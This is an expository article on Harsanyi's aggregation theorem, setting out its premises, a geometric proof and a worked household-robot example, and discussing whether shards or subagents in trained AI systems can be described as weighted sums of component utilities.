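# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applied to the subagents within one agent

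## Background: an agent made of parts that have preferences

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in decision theory about how a group's preferences relate to those of its members. The economist John Harsanyi stated it for a society and its members in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that each person ranks risky prospects consistently, that society's ranking is consistent in the same sense, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. Then society ranks prospects by a weighted sum of the people's utilities. The members must have preferences, but they need not be people. Several writers have therefore applied the theorem to the parts of a single agent, such as a person with conflicting desires or an AI system that has picked up several values in training.

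### One agent, several components

A person who chooses each day between work and play is a simple example of an agent made of parts. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) models this person with two sets of preferences, one about play and one about work. The pleasure of play comes mostly on the day itself, while the benefits of work arrive late, so working tomorrow counts for almost as much as working today. Each set makes sense on its own, but someone who adds them up may decide to play today and work from tomorrow on, then decide the same thing again every morning. The two sets of preferences explain this procrastination, which would just seem odd if we described the person as one undivided chooser.

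We call a part of an agent a component, or subagent, when we treat that part as having its own preferences. The whole is the agent that the components make up.

Learned agents, whose behaviour and values come from training rather than a designer's specification, can be described the same way. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them. In shard theory, an account of values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, a shard is an influence on decisions that forms through reinforcement and becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friendship-shard. It forms when a friend's smile triggers a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meeting. Later, when the friend is nearby, the shard inclines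 the person to spend time with them again.

According to LessWrong's reference entry on *shard theory*, a large neural network could contain quite intelligent shards, and some may be sophisticated enough for an observer to model them as negotiating with one another. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, similarly imagines an AI system as several "smaller AIs" produced by training, one concerned with helpfulness to the user and another with harmlessness. Both sources offer ways of thinking about trained systems, and neither offers measurements of one. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, reach a similar picture starting from the training text. Each author or style in that text has its own habits, and a language model that learns to imitate them all seems to end up with many tendencies, some of which compete.

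Designers also combine objectives on purpose. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob and has to turn their preferences into one course of action. The robot's designers know its components because they put them there, whereas an observer has to infer a shard from behaviour or from the network's internals.

### Preferences over lotteries

The theorem concerns choices whose results are uncertain, and it uses terms from expected utility theory. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give the example of choosing whether to take an umbrella when rain and sunshine are equally likely. Leaving it at home is a lottery with an even chance of getting wet, and taking it is a lottery in which one stays dry for certain. The probabilities are part of the lottery's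 description, so everyone who ranks lotteries uses the same ones.

An agent's preferences compare lotteries two at a time. The agent prefers x to y if it finds x at least as good as y but does not find y at least as good as x. If it finds each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, a short mathematical note, counts an agent as rational if its preferences satisfy four conditions, the expected-utility axioms:

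- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. A guest offered tea or coffee prefers tea, prefers coffee, or does not mind which.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A guest who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- Continuity: if y lies between x and z in the agent's ranking, then some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y. For someone who likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries in between, there are odds at which a gamble between a banana and a coconut is as good as a sure strawberry.
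- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers a banana to a strawberry also prefers "banana if heads, coconut if tails" to "strawberry if heads, coconut if tails".

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that these axioms amount to the maximisation of an expected value. An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a function u, its utility function, that gives each outcome a number such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high. For a lottery that yields outcome x1 with probability p1, x2 with probability p2 and so on up to xk, the expected utility is

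p1u(x1) + p2u(x2) + ... + pku(xk).

The theorem is about behaviour. As Hänni points out, an agent can have a utility function in this sense without computing utilities internally or having any concept of utility. A component of a neural network can therefore have a utility function even if no part of the network represents utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how to work out an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose a coconut has utility 0 and a banana has utility 1. If a sure strawberry is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise, the strawberry has utility 0.6. Likewise, an apple has utility 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise. Now consider a lottery with an even chance of a strawberry or an apple. Replacing each fruit with its equivalent gamble gives a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 chance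 of a banana, so the lottery has utility 0.45, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes.

The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. With the coconut at 10 and the banana at 30, the strawberry comes out at 22, the apple at 16 and the even chance at 19, and every comparison stays the same. If U represents an agent's preferences by expectation, then so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*). Changing a and b is like converting temperatures between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

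The preferences of an agent's work and play components therefore do not determine how many units of one component's utility are worth one unit of the other's. Anyone who adds the two utilities must get the weights from somewhere other than those preferences.

### When the components agree

The remaining ingredient is a link between the whole and its components. Economists use several versions, which go by the name of Vilfredo Pareto.

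Pareto indifference, the weakest condition, requires the whole agent to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every component is. For example, if a commuter's only components are the wish to work and the wish to play, and the bus and the tram serve each wish equally well, the commuter is indifferent between them.

Semistrong Pareto requires that if every component finds x at least as good as y, so does the whole. Applying this in both directions gives Pareto indifference. Strong Pareto also requires that if every component finds x at least as good as y and some component strictly prefers x, the whole strictly prefers x. If work goes equally well in two cafés and one of them is more fun, a commuter who satisfies strong Pareto prefers the fun one.

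With these definitions in place, Harsanyi's result takes a compact form. If the components and the whole all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and Pareto indifference holds, then the utility of the whole is

c + w1u1 + w2u2 + ... + wnun,

where u1 to un are the components' utilities and c and the weights w1 to wn are fixed numbers. The stronger conditions restrict the weights, as Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out. Under Pareto indifference alone a weight may be negative. Semistrong Pareto makes it possible to choose weights that are all zero or more, and strong Pareto weights that are all above zero.

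Pareto indifference allows negative weights. Hänni notes that a whole whose utility is minus the sum of its components' utilities still satisfies the condition, although it works against every one of them. Pitis nevertheless prefers this weaker condition, because some of the preferences in the pool may be deviant. If everybody except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the group may reasonably want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. The same presumably applies to a bad habit that an AI system has acquired in training. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi also used Pareto indifference in his 1955 paper and suggested in a footnote that one might add a strong version.

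### From societies to single agents

Before Harsanyi, the classic results on social welfare left out uncertainty. Mongin and Pivato observe that the fundamental theorems of welfare economics and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem on collective choice assume that people know exactly which alternatives they are ranking. Harsanyi added uncertainty by using von Neumann and Morgenstern's new theory. His short 1953 paper sketched an argument about an impartial observer who judges a society without knowing which position in it will be his own. If every position is equally likely, the observer ranks societies by average utility. Harsanyi's 1955 paper repeated the argument and added the aggregation theorem. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that his proof of the theorem contained a mistake. Later writers supplied sound proofs.

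Harsanyi wanted a modern foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the good is the sum of everyone's well-being. Amartya Sen and others denied that his theorem provides one. A standard objection is that the utility numbers come from preferences over gambles, and nobody has shown that they measure well-being. This objection is much weaker when the theorem is applied within a single agent, because one can work out how the agent's preferences depend on those of its subagents without deciding whether the subagents have any well-being to measure.

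The move from societies to single agents came in stages. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applied the theorem to a single AI system instead of a society, but the preferences being combined still belonged to separate people. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such a system should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

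Hänni's note also applies the idea within a single person. After alien species that agree on common goals, the European Union and families, it lists a person deciding on behalf of future "timeselves", a person unsure which of several moral theories is right, and a person trying to embody a set of virtues. Hänni is cautious about some of these cases, since it is unclear, for instance, whether a moral theory built on duties corresponds to any rational ranking of ways the universe could be. In the same year, Pitis wrote that the preferences to combine may belong to an agent's several principals or may be "a single individual's competing interests", and derived an impossibility result for components that discount the future differently.

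Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, asked in 2025 what a coalition of expected-utility maximisers would look like if it formed one agent. Ngo gave Harsanyi's weighted sum as the standard answer, but argued that it is too inflexible. Lee and colleagues, including Ngo, then used a weighted sum to describe the inside of a neural network. In their model, a subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns. They chose the logarithm because language models are trained on that quantity. The utility of the composite is the weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. They adopted this rule from welfare economics as an established one, so they apply the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem to networks without testing whether networks meet its premises.

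### Rational parts, a rational whole and respect for agreement

Applied to a single agent, the theorem requires each component to satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Each component must therefore have preferences over lotteries, which a score for outcomes alone does not provide. *Harsanyi's trick*, a blog essay, considers a traveller who cares only about how far away a holiday is and how long it lasts. The traveller values a lottery between holidays at its expected value, and the essay also stipulates that the remoteness of a lottery is the average remoteness of the trips in it, with the same rule for duration. It follows that the values of distance and duration add up, with no interaction between them and no diminishing returns. This result depends on the stipulation about averages, which makes an even chance of a very distant trip or none count as exactly as remote as a sure trip of half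 the distance.

The theorem also requires the whole agent to have rational preferences, which rational parts do not guarantee. Suppose three parts settle every choice by majority vote, and they rank three options as x, y, z; as y, z, x; and as z, x, y. Although each ranking is transitive, two of the three parts prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The whole agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

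Finally, the whole must respect its parts' agreement, at least by satisfying Pareto indifference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that in the social setting, such a condition was meant to exclude any interests of a state beyond those of its citizens. Within one agent, it would exclude any preferences of the whole beyond those of its parts, but Hänni suspects that the human mind has such preferences. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that small violations of the condition have limited effects. If the whole never ranks a unanimously favoured option below its rival by more than some amount ε, measured on the whole's utility scale, then its utility stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. This result assumes that both the parts and the whole have expected-utility preferences.

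## The theorem, its proof and a worked example

### A robot with two components

In this example, a household robot's behaviour comes from two components. One has higher utility when the housework is finished fast, and the other when the house is left tidy. The table gives each component's utility for the four ways a job can end, followed by two candidate utilities for the robot as a whole.

| Outcome | Speed, u1 | Tidiness, u2 | 2u1 + u2 | Both or nothing |
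|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast and tidy | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B: fast and messy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C: slow and tidy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: slow and messy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both candidates look sensible. A robot with the utility 2u1 + u2 likes speed and tidiness, but takes speed if it can have only one. A both-or-nothing robot values a job only if it is fast and tidy.

Only 2u1 + u2 satisfies Pareto indifference. To see why, compare a coin flip between A and D with a coin flip between B and C. Either way the job has an even chance of being fast, so the speed component has an expected utility of 1/2 from both coin flips. The job also has an even chance of being tidy either way, so the tidiness component is indifferent too. The whole robot must then be indifferent, which means that

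u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C).

For 2u1 + u2 the two sides are 3 + 0 and 2 + 1, which are equal. For the both-or-nothing utility they are 1 + 0 and 0 + 0, so that robot prefers the coin flip between A and D. Its utility depends on whether speed and tidiness come together, and neither component's utility does. The equality also fails for a robot that is satisfied by achieving either goal, with utilities (1, 1, 1, 0), but this robot prefers the coin flip between B and C.

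Conversely, every utility that satisfies the equation is a weighted sum. If c = u(D), w1 = u(B) − u(D) and w2 = u(C) − u(D), the formula c + w1u1 + w2u2 gives the right values for B, C and D. For A it gives u(B) + u(C) − u(D), which equals u(A) by the equation. So the robot's utility is a weighted sum exactly when the robot values the two coin flips equally.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build their informal proof on the same pair of gambles. In their version, Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, either both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the other, exactly one of them gets the fruit they like. Each person has the same chances in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the sum comes mainly from expected utility theory. The Pareto condition plays a smaller part, linking benefits that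 arrive together to benefits that arrive separately.

### The exact statement

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, x1 to xm, and consider all lotteries over them. The theorem has three premises:

- Each component, from 1 to n, satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and u1 to un are the components' utility functions.
- The whole satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and u is its utility function.
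- The whole satisfies Pareto indifference.

Then there are numbers c, w1, ..., wn such that, for every outcome x,

u(x) = c + w1u1(x) + w2u2(x) + ... + wnun(x).

The equation holds with the same numbers for every outcome. It therefore also holds for every lottery, because an expected utility is an average of the utilities of outcomes, and taking the same average of both sides keeps them equal.

Conversely, if u has this form, two lotteries that give every component the same expected utility also give the whole agent the same expected utility. So for agents who satisfy the axioms, Pareto indifference and the weighted sum are equivalent.

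The restriction to finitely many outcomes only keeps the proof short. *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) proves the theorem for any collection of options that can be mixed in given proportions, and Mongin and Pivato mention a version for infinitely many individuals.

### The proof

Hänni gives a short geometric proof, adapted from one Peter Hammond published in 1992. The proof represents a utility function u as a list of m numbers, one per outcome, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) for the speed component, and a lottery p as a list of the m outcomes' probabilities. The expected utility of p is the scalar product u · p, the sum of the products of matching entries. Two lists are perpendicular if their scalar product is zero.

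1. Let u0 be the constant list (1, 1, ..., 1), and let S be the set of all lists of the form cu0 + w1u1 + ... + wnun, with any numbers as coefficients. The theorem amounts to the claim that u belongs to S.
2. Drop a perpendicular from u onto S. This splits u into two parts, u = s + r, where s belongs to S and the remainder r is perpendicular to everything in S. If S were a floor and u a stick leaning above it, s would be the stick's shadow at noon and r the vertical line from the shadow's end to the stick's tip. The rest of the proof shows that r is zero.
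3. Start from the uniform lottery μ, which gives every outcome the probability 1/m, and shift it slightly along the remainder: ν = μ + εr, where ε is a small positive number. Since r is perpendicular to u0, its entries add up to zero, so the entries of ν still add up to one. Every entry of μ is positive, so a small enough ε keeps every entry of ν positive. Therefore ν is a lottery.
4. Every component is indifferent between μ and ν. Component i's expected utility from ν is ui · μ + ε(ui · r), and the last term vanishes because r is perpendicular to ui.
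5. By Pareto indifference, the whole is also indifferent between μ and ν, so u · r = 0. But u · r = s · r + r · r, and s · r is zero because s belongs to S. Hence r · r = 0. Since r · r is the sum of the squares of r's entries, every entry is zero. So u = s, and u belongs to S.

For the robot, a list is perpendicular to u0, u1 and u2 exactly when it is a multiple of (1, −1, −1, 1). Shifting the probabilities in this direction makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely, but doesn't change the chances of a fast job or a tidy job. The utility (3, 2, 1, 0) has no component in this direction, since 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0.

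The both-or-nothing utility (1, 0, 0, 0) splits into s = (3/4, 1/4, 1/4, −1/4), which equals −1/4 + u1/2 + u2/2, and the remainder r = (1/4, −1/4, −1/4, 1/4). With ε = 0.4, the shift turns the uniform lottery into (0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35). The job is still fast with probability 0.5 and tidy with probability 0.5, but the chance that it is both rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and so does the whole's expected utility. With ε = 1 the shifted lottery is the coin flip between A and D, and with ε = −1 it is the coin flip between B and C.

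If a whole is not a weighted sum of its supposed components, an observer can use r to find a pair of lotteries between which all the components are indifferent but the whole is not. If the whole's violations of Pareto indifference are all small, r is also small.

### What lotteries and independence contribute

Without lotteries, the robot could have almost any preferences. No two of the four sure outcomes leave both components indifferent, so Pareto indifference would never apply. Even strong Pareto would allow the utility (4, 1, 1, 0), which gives a bonus when both goals succeed. This utility ranks A first and D last, as both components do, and favours an improvement in either goal. The coin flips exclude it because both components are indifferent between the flip over A and D and the flip over B and C, but it gives the first an expected utility of 2 and the second an expected utility of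 1.

The proof by Coulhon and Mongin makes it easy to see where each premise is used. For the robot, each lottery has a pair of expected utilities, one for speed and one for tidiness. Pareto indifference means that the whole's evaluation of a lottery is a function F of this pair alone. Any two lotteries can be mixed, so the possible pairs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The whole's expected utility for a mixture is the weighted average of its expected utilities for the lotteries being mixed, so F preserves weighted averages. On a convex set, a function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant.

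The proof uses the whole agent's independence axiom only to show that F turns averages into averages. Suppose the robot violates the axiom by valuing each lottery at the lower of the two subagents' expected utilities. It still satisfies Pareto indifference, because its valuation depends only on those two numbers. It values a sure B and a sure C at 0 each, but a coin flip between them at 1/2. Under independence, since the robot values B and C equally, replacing C with B in the coin flip should make no difference, so the flip should be exactly as good as a sure B.

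The components must also satisfy independence. In step 4 of Hänni's proof, the shift along r leaves each component's expected utility unchanged, but this makes the component indifferent between the two lotteries only because it ranks lotteries by expected utility. A tidiness component that especially disliked uncertainty about the state of the house might well prefer one of them.

### Repairs and later proofs

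The theorem is true, but Harsanyi's original proof relied on implicit assumptions that it does not need. Border (1985) points this out in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* and gives a proof without them. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin identify one of these assumptions, that for every individual there is a pair of lotteries between which only that individual is not indifferent. Harsanyi published another version of the proof in 1977, in which Coulhon and Mongin found a faulty step that they were able to repair.

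*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* includes a proof that doesn't rely on other mathematical theorems. It starts from a table with one row for each subagent's utility function, one row of ones for the constant, and one column for each outcome. The proof sets aside outcomes whose columns are linear combinations of the others, one at a time, until the remaining columns are independent. On the remaining outcomes, a weighted sum of the rows can match any utility function the whole might have. Pareto indifference then fixes the whole's utility for the outcomes that were set aside.

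In the robot's table, the column for D equals the column for B plus the column for C minus the column for A. If a whole has utilities 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, those three values alone determine the weights w1 = 2 and w2 = 1 and the constant c = 0. Because of the coin flips, its utility for D must be 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, which matches the weighted sum. For the both-or-nothing robot, the same calculation gives −1 for D, but its actual utility is 0.

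### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, so the whole can even oppose all its components. For the robot, −u1 − u2 = (−2, −1, −1, 0) passes the coin-flip test because −2 + 0 = −1 − 1. The utility u1 − u2 = (0, 1, −1, 0), which increases with speed and decreases with tidiness, also passes. Negative weights are allowed because Pareto indifference applies only when every component is indifferent, and reversing a component's preferences doesn't change which options it is indifferent between.

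Hänni also considers a whole with a single component. The whole's utility is c + w1u1, so it has the same preferences as its component if w1 is positive, the opposite preferences if w1 is negative, and is indifferent between all outcomes if w1 is zero.

Semistrong Pareto excludes negative weights in the robot. A and C are both tidy, and A is faster, so both components find A at least as good as C. The whole must then also find A at least as good, so u(A) − u(C), which equals w1, is at least zero. Comparing A with B likewise shows that w2 is at least zero. A weight of zero is still possible. For example, if the robot's utility is u1, it ignores tidiness and is indifferent between A and B. Strong Pareto excludes this, because the tidiness component strictly prefers A and the speed component is indifferent, so the whole must strictly prefer A.

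This argument requires pairs of outcomes that differ for only one component, and such pairs may not exist. Hänni's general argument uses the cone K of all lists c + w1u1 + ... + wnun, where c is any number and the weights are zero or more. Suppose that u lies outside K. Then a plane through the origin separates u from K, so there is a list v such that v · k is at least zero for every k in K, while v · u is negative. K contains every constant list, both positive and negative, so the entries of v must sum to zero. Shifting the uniform lottery slightly along v therefore gives another lottery, which is at least as good as the uniform one for every component but worse for the whole. This contradicts semistrong Pareto, so u must belong to K.

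Writers have disagreed about whether strong Pareto yields positive weights when some components' utilities are weighted sums of others. Coulhon and Mongin thought that it might not, and that counterexamples were easy to find. Later work supports Harsanyi's original expectation that it does. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) derives restrictions on the signs of the weights from stronger unanimity conditions, and Mongin and Pivato state that under strict Pareto one can choose positive weights.

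The cone shows why the later view is right. If u belongs to K but cannot be written with all weights positive, it lies on the boundary of K. Then there is a list v, perpendicular to u and u0, for which v · ui is never negative and is positive for at least one component. Shifting the uniform lottery along v gives a lottery that every component finds at least as good and some component strictly prefers, yet the whole agent is indifferent, which violates strong Pareto.

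The strict part of strong Pareto usually implies Pareto indifference. Hänni notes that this follows if there is at least one pair of lotteries that all the components rank the same way, at least one of them strictly. In the robot, A and D are such a pair. Suppose both components were indifferent between lotteries x and y, yet the whole strictly preferred y. If x is mixed with a small chance of A, and y with an equally small chance of D, both components prefer the mixture that contains x. But if the chance is small enough, the whole still prefers the mixture that contains y, which violates the strict part.

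### When the weights are unique

The robot's behaviour determines its weights because its two components have affinely independent utilities, meaning that neither equals a multiple of the other plus a constant. Any other values for c, w1 and w2 would give the wrong utility for some outcome. The whole's utility scale is arbitrary, however, and doubling u doubles both weights, so Pivato describes the weights as unique up to a common factor. The components' scales are arbitrary too. Doubling the numbers on the speed component's scale halves its weight, so the size of a weight alone does not measure a component's influence.

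Suppose we add a third component that seeks the owner's approval. The owner gives one point for a fast job and one for a tidy job, so u3 = u1 + u2 = (2, 1, 1, 0). The robot as a whole still has the utility (3, 2, 1, 0). We can write this as 2u1 + u2, leaving approval out, or as u1 + u3, leaving tidiness out. More generally, the weights 2 − t, 1 − t and t for speed, tidiness and approval give the same utility for every number t. If t is between 0 and 1, all three weights are positive.

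Coulhon and Mongin consider removing this freedom by keeping as many affinely independent components as possible and giving the rest a weight of zero. The remaining weights are then unique, but they depend on which components one keeps. Keeping speed and tidiness gives them weights of 2 and 1, keeping speed and approval gives 1 and 1, and keeping tidiness and approval gives −1 and 2. In the last case tidiness has a negative weight, although the robot behaves exactly as before. Coulhon and Mongin accept that this reduces the arbitrariness without removing it.

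They also prove that affine independence holds exactly when, for every component, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that component has a preference. The robot with only speed and tidiness meets this condition, since only the speed component has a preference between A and C and only the tidiness component has one between A and B. Their proof uses Harsanyi's theorem. If some component has no such pair, it is indifferent whenever all the others are. This is Pareto indifference with that component in place of the whole, so its utility is a weighted sum of the others' utilities plus a constant. Amarante (2017), in *Uniqueness of the weights in Harsanyi-type theorems*, derives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness from a theorem in functional analysis.

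With m outcomes, at most m − 1 utilities can be affinely independent, so the weights are never unique when the whole has more than m − 1 components. When the number of independent utilities reaches m − 1, the theorem no longer restricts the whole. Suppose the robot's third component has the both-or-nothing utility (1, 0, 0, 0) instead of seeking approval. Every list of four numbers is then a weighted sum of u1, u2, u3 and a constant. The only perpendicular remainder is zero, and no two different lotteries leave all three components indifferent. The proof in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* treats this as a separate case because the weighted sum exists without using Pareto indifference.

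### The same weights in every situation

The weights w1 to wn are the same for every outcome. An outcome can include the circumstances in which something happens, and Hänni takes each outcome to be a complete history of the world. A whole that satisfies the premises therefore cannot give a component more weight in one situation than in another.

Suppose the robot uses 2u1 + u2 on ordinary days and u1 + 2u2 when there are guests in the house. The components evaluate a job as before, whether or not there are guests. A coin flip decides whether guests will come, and the robot has to choose between two plans:

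- Under plan P, it does a fast, messy job if guests come and a slow, tidy one if they do not.
- Under plan Q, it does a slow, tidy job if guests come and a fast, messy one if they do not.

Both plans give an even chance of a fast job and an even chance of a tidy one, so both components are indifferent. But the whole's utility is 1 under plan P, whether or not guests come, and 2 under plan Q. The whole therefore strictly prefers plan Q, and this preference violates Pareto indifference. Adding a constant to its utility on days with guests does not change this preference, because guests are equally likely under both plans.

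A robot can still put tidiness first when guests come if its tidiness component values a tidy house more on those days. Let a tidy house be worth 4 to this component when there are guests and 1 when there are not. With the fixed weights 2 and 1, a fast, messy job then has utility 2 when there are guests and a slow, tidy one has utility 4, so the robot chooses tidiness. Since the tidiness component now prefers plan Q, the whole may prefer it too. Similarly, a shard that is active only in some contexts can fit the theorem if its own utility function is flat elsewhere, but not if its preferences stay the same and the whole changes their weight.

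The weights are constant only as long as the components' utilities stay the same. As Coulhon and Mongin stress, the theorem concerns one given set of utility functions and does not require the same weights for a different set. If further training changes the utility function of the robot's tidiness component, the retrained robot can satisfy every premise with entirely new weights.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, gives conditions under which the weights stay the same even then. He considers a rule that turns every possible set of component utilities into a ranking for the whole. Besides Pareto indifference and the expected-utility axioms, he requires that the whole's ranking of two options depend only on the components' utilities for those two. If the options are varied enough, the rule must use the same weights for every set of utilities. A related result by d'Aspremont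 and Mongin keeps the components' preferences fixed and varies only their utility scales. If swapping utility levels between components also makes no difference to the whole, all the weights are equal. Harsanyi's theorem includes neither of these extra requirements.

The whole must also have a single ranking that stays the same whatever options are available. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* studies a rule without this requirement. For each menu of options, the rule rescales every individual's utility so that the worst option on the menu has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, then adds the rescaled utilities.

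With the original menu of A, B, C and D, the rule gives the robot the utility u1 + u2, so B and C tie. If we add E, a slow job that leaves the house spotless, with utility 0 for speed and 4 for tidiness, the rule divides all the tidiness utilities by 4. B still scores 1, but C now scores 1/4, so the robot prefers B to C because E is available, even though it may not choose E. On each menu the robot maximises a weighted sum, as the theorem requires, but adding E lowers the weight of tidiness from 1 to 1/4.

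## What counts as a component and what the weighted sum says about it

### Preferences about everything

Harsanyi's theorem starts from a list of components and gives no method for making one. Every component on the list must satisfy completeness, so it must rank any two lotteries, including lotteries over outcomes that have nothing to do with it. A person without an opinion can usually form one when asked, but it is unclear what asking a shard in a trained network would involve.

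In a December 2022 summary of shard theory, the forum writer LawrenceC gives the example of a baby's juice-shard, which forms when the taste of sugar triggers a reward. The shard pushes the baby towards juice by influencing a planner. If recalling a memory of juice has led to plans with more juice, reinforcement shapes the shard to recall that memory at the right moments. But if the shard has never directed the planner's attention to a juice pouch, it is no more likely to do so than to do anything else at random. By default, a shard carries out learned strategies and does no planning.

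LawrenceC contrasts shards with the subagents in other models, where each subagent maximises a utility function. Shards need not be rational, and some are inactive most of the time. In the comments on the post, a writer on subagent models replied that subagents can be dormant too, and that some merely follow habits. LawrenceC found "habitual subagents" odd, since "agent" implies some pursuit of goals.

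Inactivity causes a problem for the theorem even if we count an inactive shard as indifferent. Suppose the juice-shard is active only in the kitchen, where it favours juice (utility 1) over no juice (utility 0). The theorem also needs a utility b for a day at the beach, where the shard never becomes active. Counting the shard as indifferent there makes b the same for everything that might happen at the beach, but does not determine its value. If b is 0, the shard ranks a kitchen with juice above the beach, which counts in favour of going home. If b is 1, it ranks the beach above a kitchen without juice, which counts in favour of staying away. If b is 1/2, it ranks the beach equal to a kitchen with an even chance of juice. The shard behaves the same way in the kitchen in all three cases. The constant c in the theorem cannot correct a wrong choice of b, because c is the same for every outcome.

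Some shards do choose between contexts. In LawrenceC's account, an agentic shard pursues a goal strategically in all contexts. A "be healthy" shard, for example, might steer a person away from a candy store so that the candy-shard never becomes active. That behaviour is evidence of how the shard ranks being in the store against being elsewhere. According to shard theory, agentic shards gradually take control, partly because the shards whose contexts they avoid receive no further reinforcement. If so, training would move a system towards components that meet the theorem's requirement. LawrenceC also expects agency to increase as a system becomes more coherent, but thinks that the shards may merge instead of competing for power, which would leave only one component if the merger were complete.

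Mongin and Pivato mention a version of the theorem that relaxes the requirement by allowing incomplete preferences. It represents each party by a set of utility functions instead of one.

Quintin Pope divides human values into two parts in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). The first is a bias toward thinking of some plans rather than others. People who think about getting someone's mother out of a burning building first imagine firefighters rescuing her, and probably not an explosion that throws her body clear. The second is a ranking of the plans they think of. Only the ranking resembles the preferences in Harsanyi's theorem. An agent may be unlikely to think of the plan it would rank first, and an observer who infers preferences from choices alone would then get the ranking wrong.

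Designers have built context-bound values into agents. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent's values by ten activation levels, based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The context determines the levels, and the two together determine how likely each action is. An activation level measures how relevant a value is to the current situation, but it does not rank outcomes. We could give each value a utility function and use the activation levels as weights. The weights would then change with the context, as they do for the robot that puts tidiness first when guests come, and the whole agent's preferences could violate Pareto indifference in the same way.

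A competing view within shard theory starts from the whole agent, whose utility function is too complex for a brain to represent in one piece, so the brain relies on many small computations, each activated when a relevant opportunity appears. Shards are then the terms of one factored utility function, and the juice-shard does not need a b of its own. Only the total for a day at the beach matters, and moving some of it from one shard to another changes nothing about the agent. The drawback is that this makes Harsanyi's theorem trivial, because if components are by definition terms that add up to the whole's utility, Pareto indifference and the weighted sum both hold automatically.

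### Dividing the same agent in different ways

The household robot's utility, (3, 2, 1, 0), is 2u1 + u2, where u1 = (1, 1, 0, 0) is speed and u2 = (1, 0, 1, 0) is tidiness. It is also v1 + v2, where v1 = (2, 1, 1, 0) is the wish for the owner's approval and v2 = (1, 1, 0, 0) is speed again.

A stranger description also fits the robot. Suppose one component seeks approval and the other, with utilities (−1, 0, −1, 0), likes mess. If approval has weight 2 and mess has weight 1, the sum is (4, 2, 2, 0) + (−1, 0, −1, 0) = (3, 2, 1, 0). Both weights are positive, so the robot satisfies strong Pareto with respect to these components as well. Someone who accepted this description would conclude that the robot likes mess, although it always prefers a tidy job to an equally fast messy one.

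Any utility function z can be one of the components, since u = z + (u − z). The robot's choices cannot be evidence for one division over another, because every division predicts the same choices.

Intervening on the robot's internals could help show which components it has. Suppose an engineer disables the speed component without changing the other. A robot made of speed and tidiness is left with (1, 0, 1, 0), so it prefers a slow, tidy job to a fast, messy one. A robot made of approval and speed is left with (2, 1, 1, 0), so it finds the two jobs equally good. But the engineer must already know which part of the machine to disable. LawrenceC wrote in 2022 that shard theory had neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for finding the shards in a given agent.

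### When every utility function is a weighted sum

Pareto indifference excludes nothing once the robot has a third, perfectionist component with the both-or-nothing utilities u3 = (1, 0, 0, 0). For any utility function u, the equation u = c + w1u1 + w2u2 + w3u3 then holds with

c = u(D), w1 = u(B) − u(D), w2 = u(C) − u(D), w3 = u(A) + u(D) − u(B) − u(C).

The theorem still gives a correct description of the robot, but the same description would fit every other robot.

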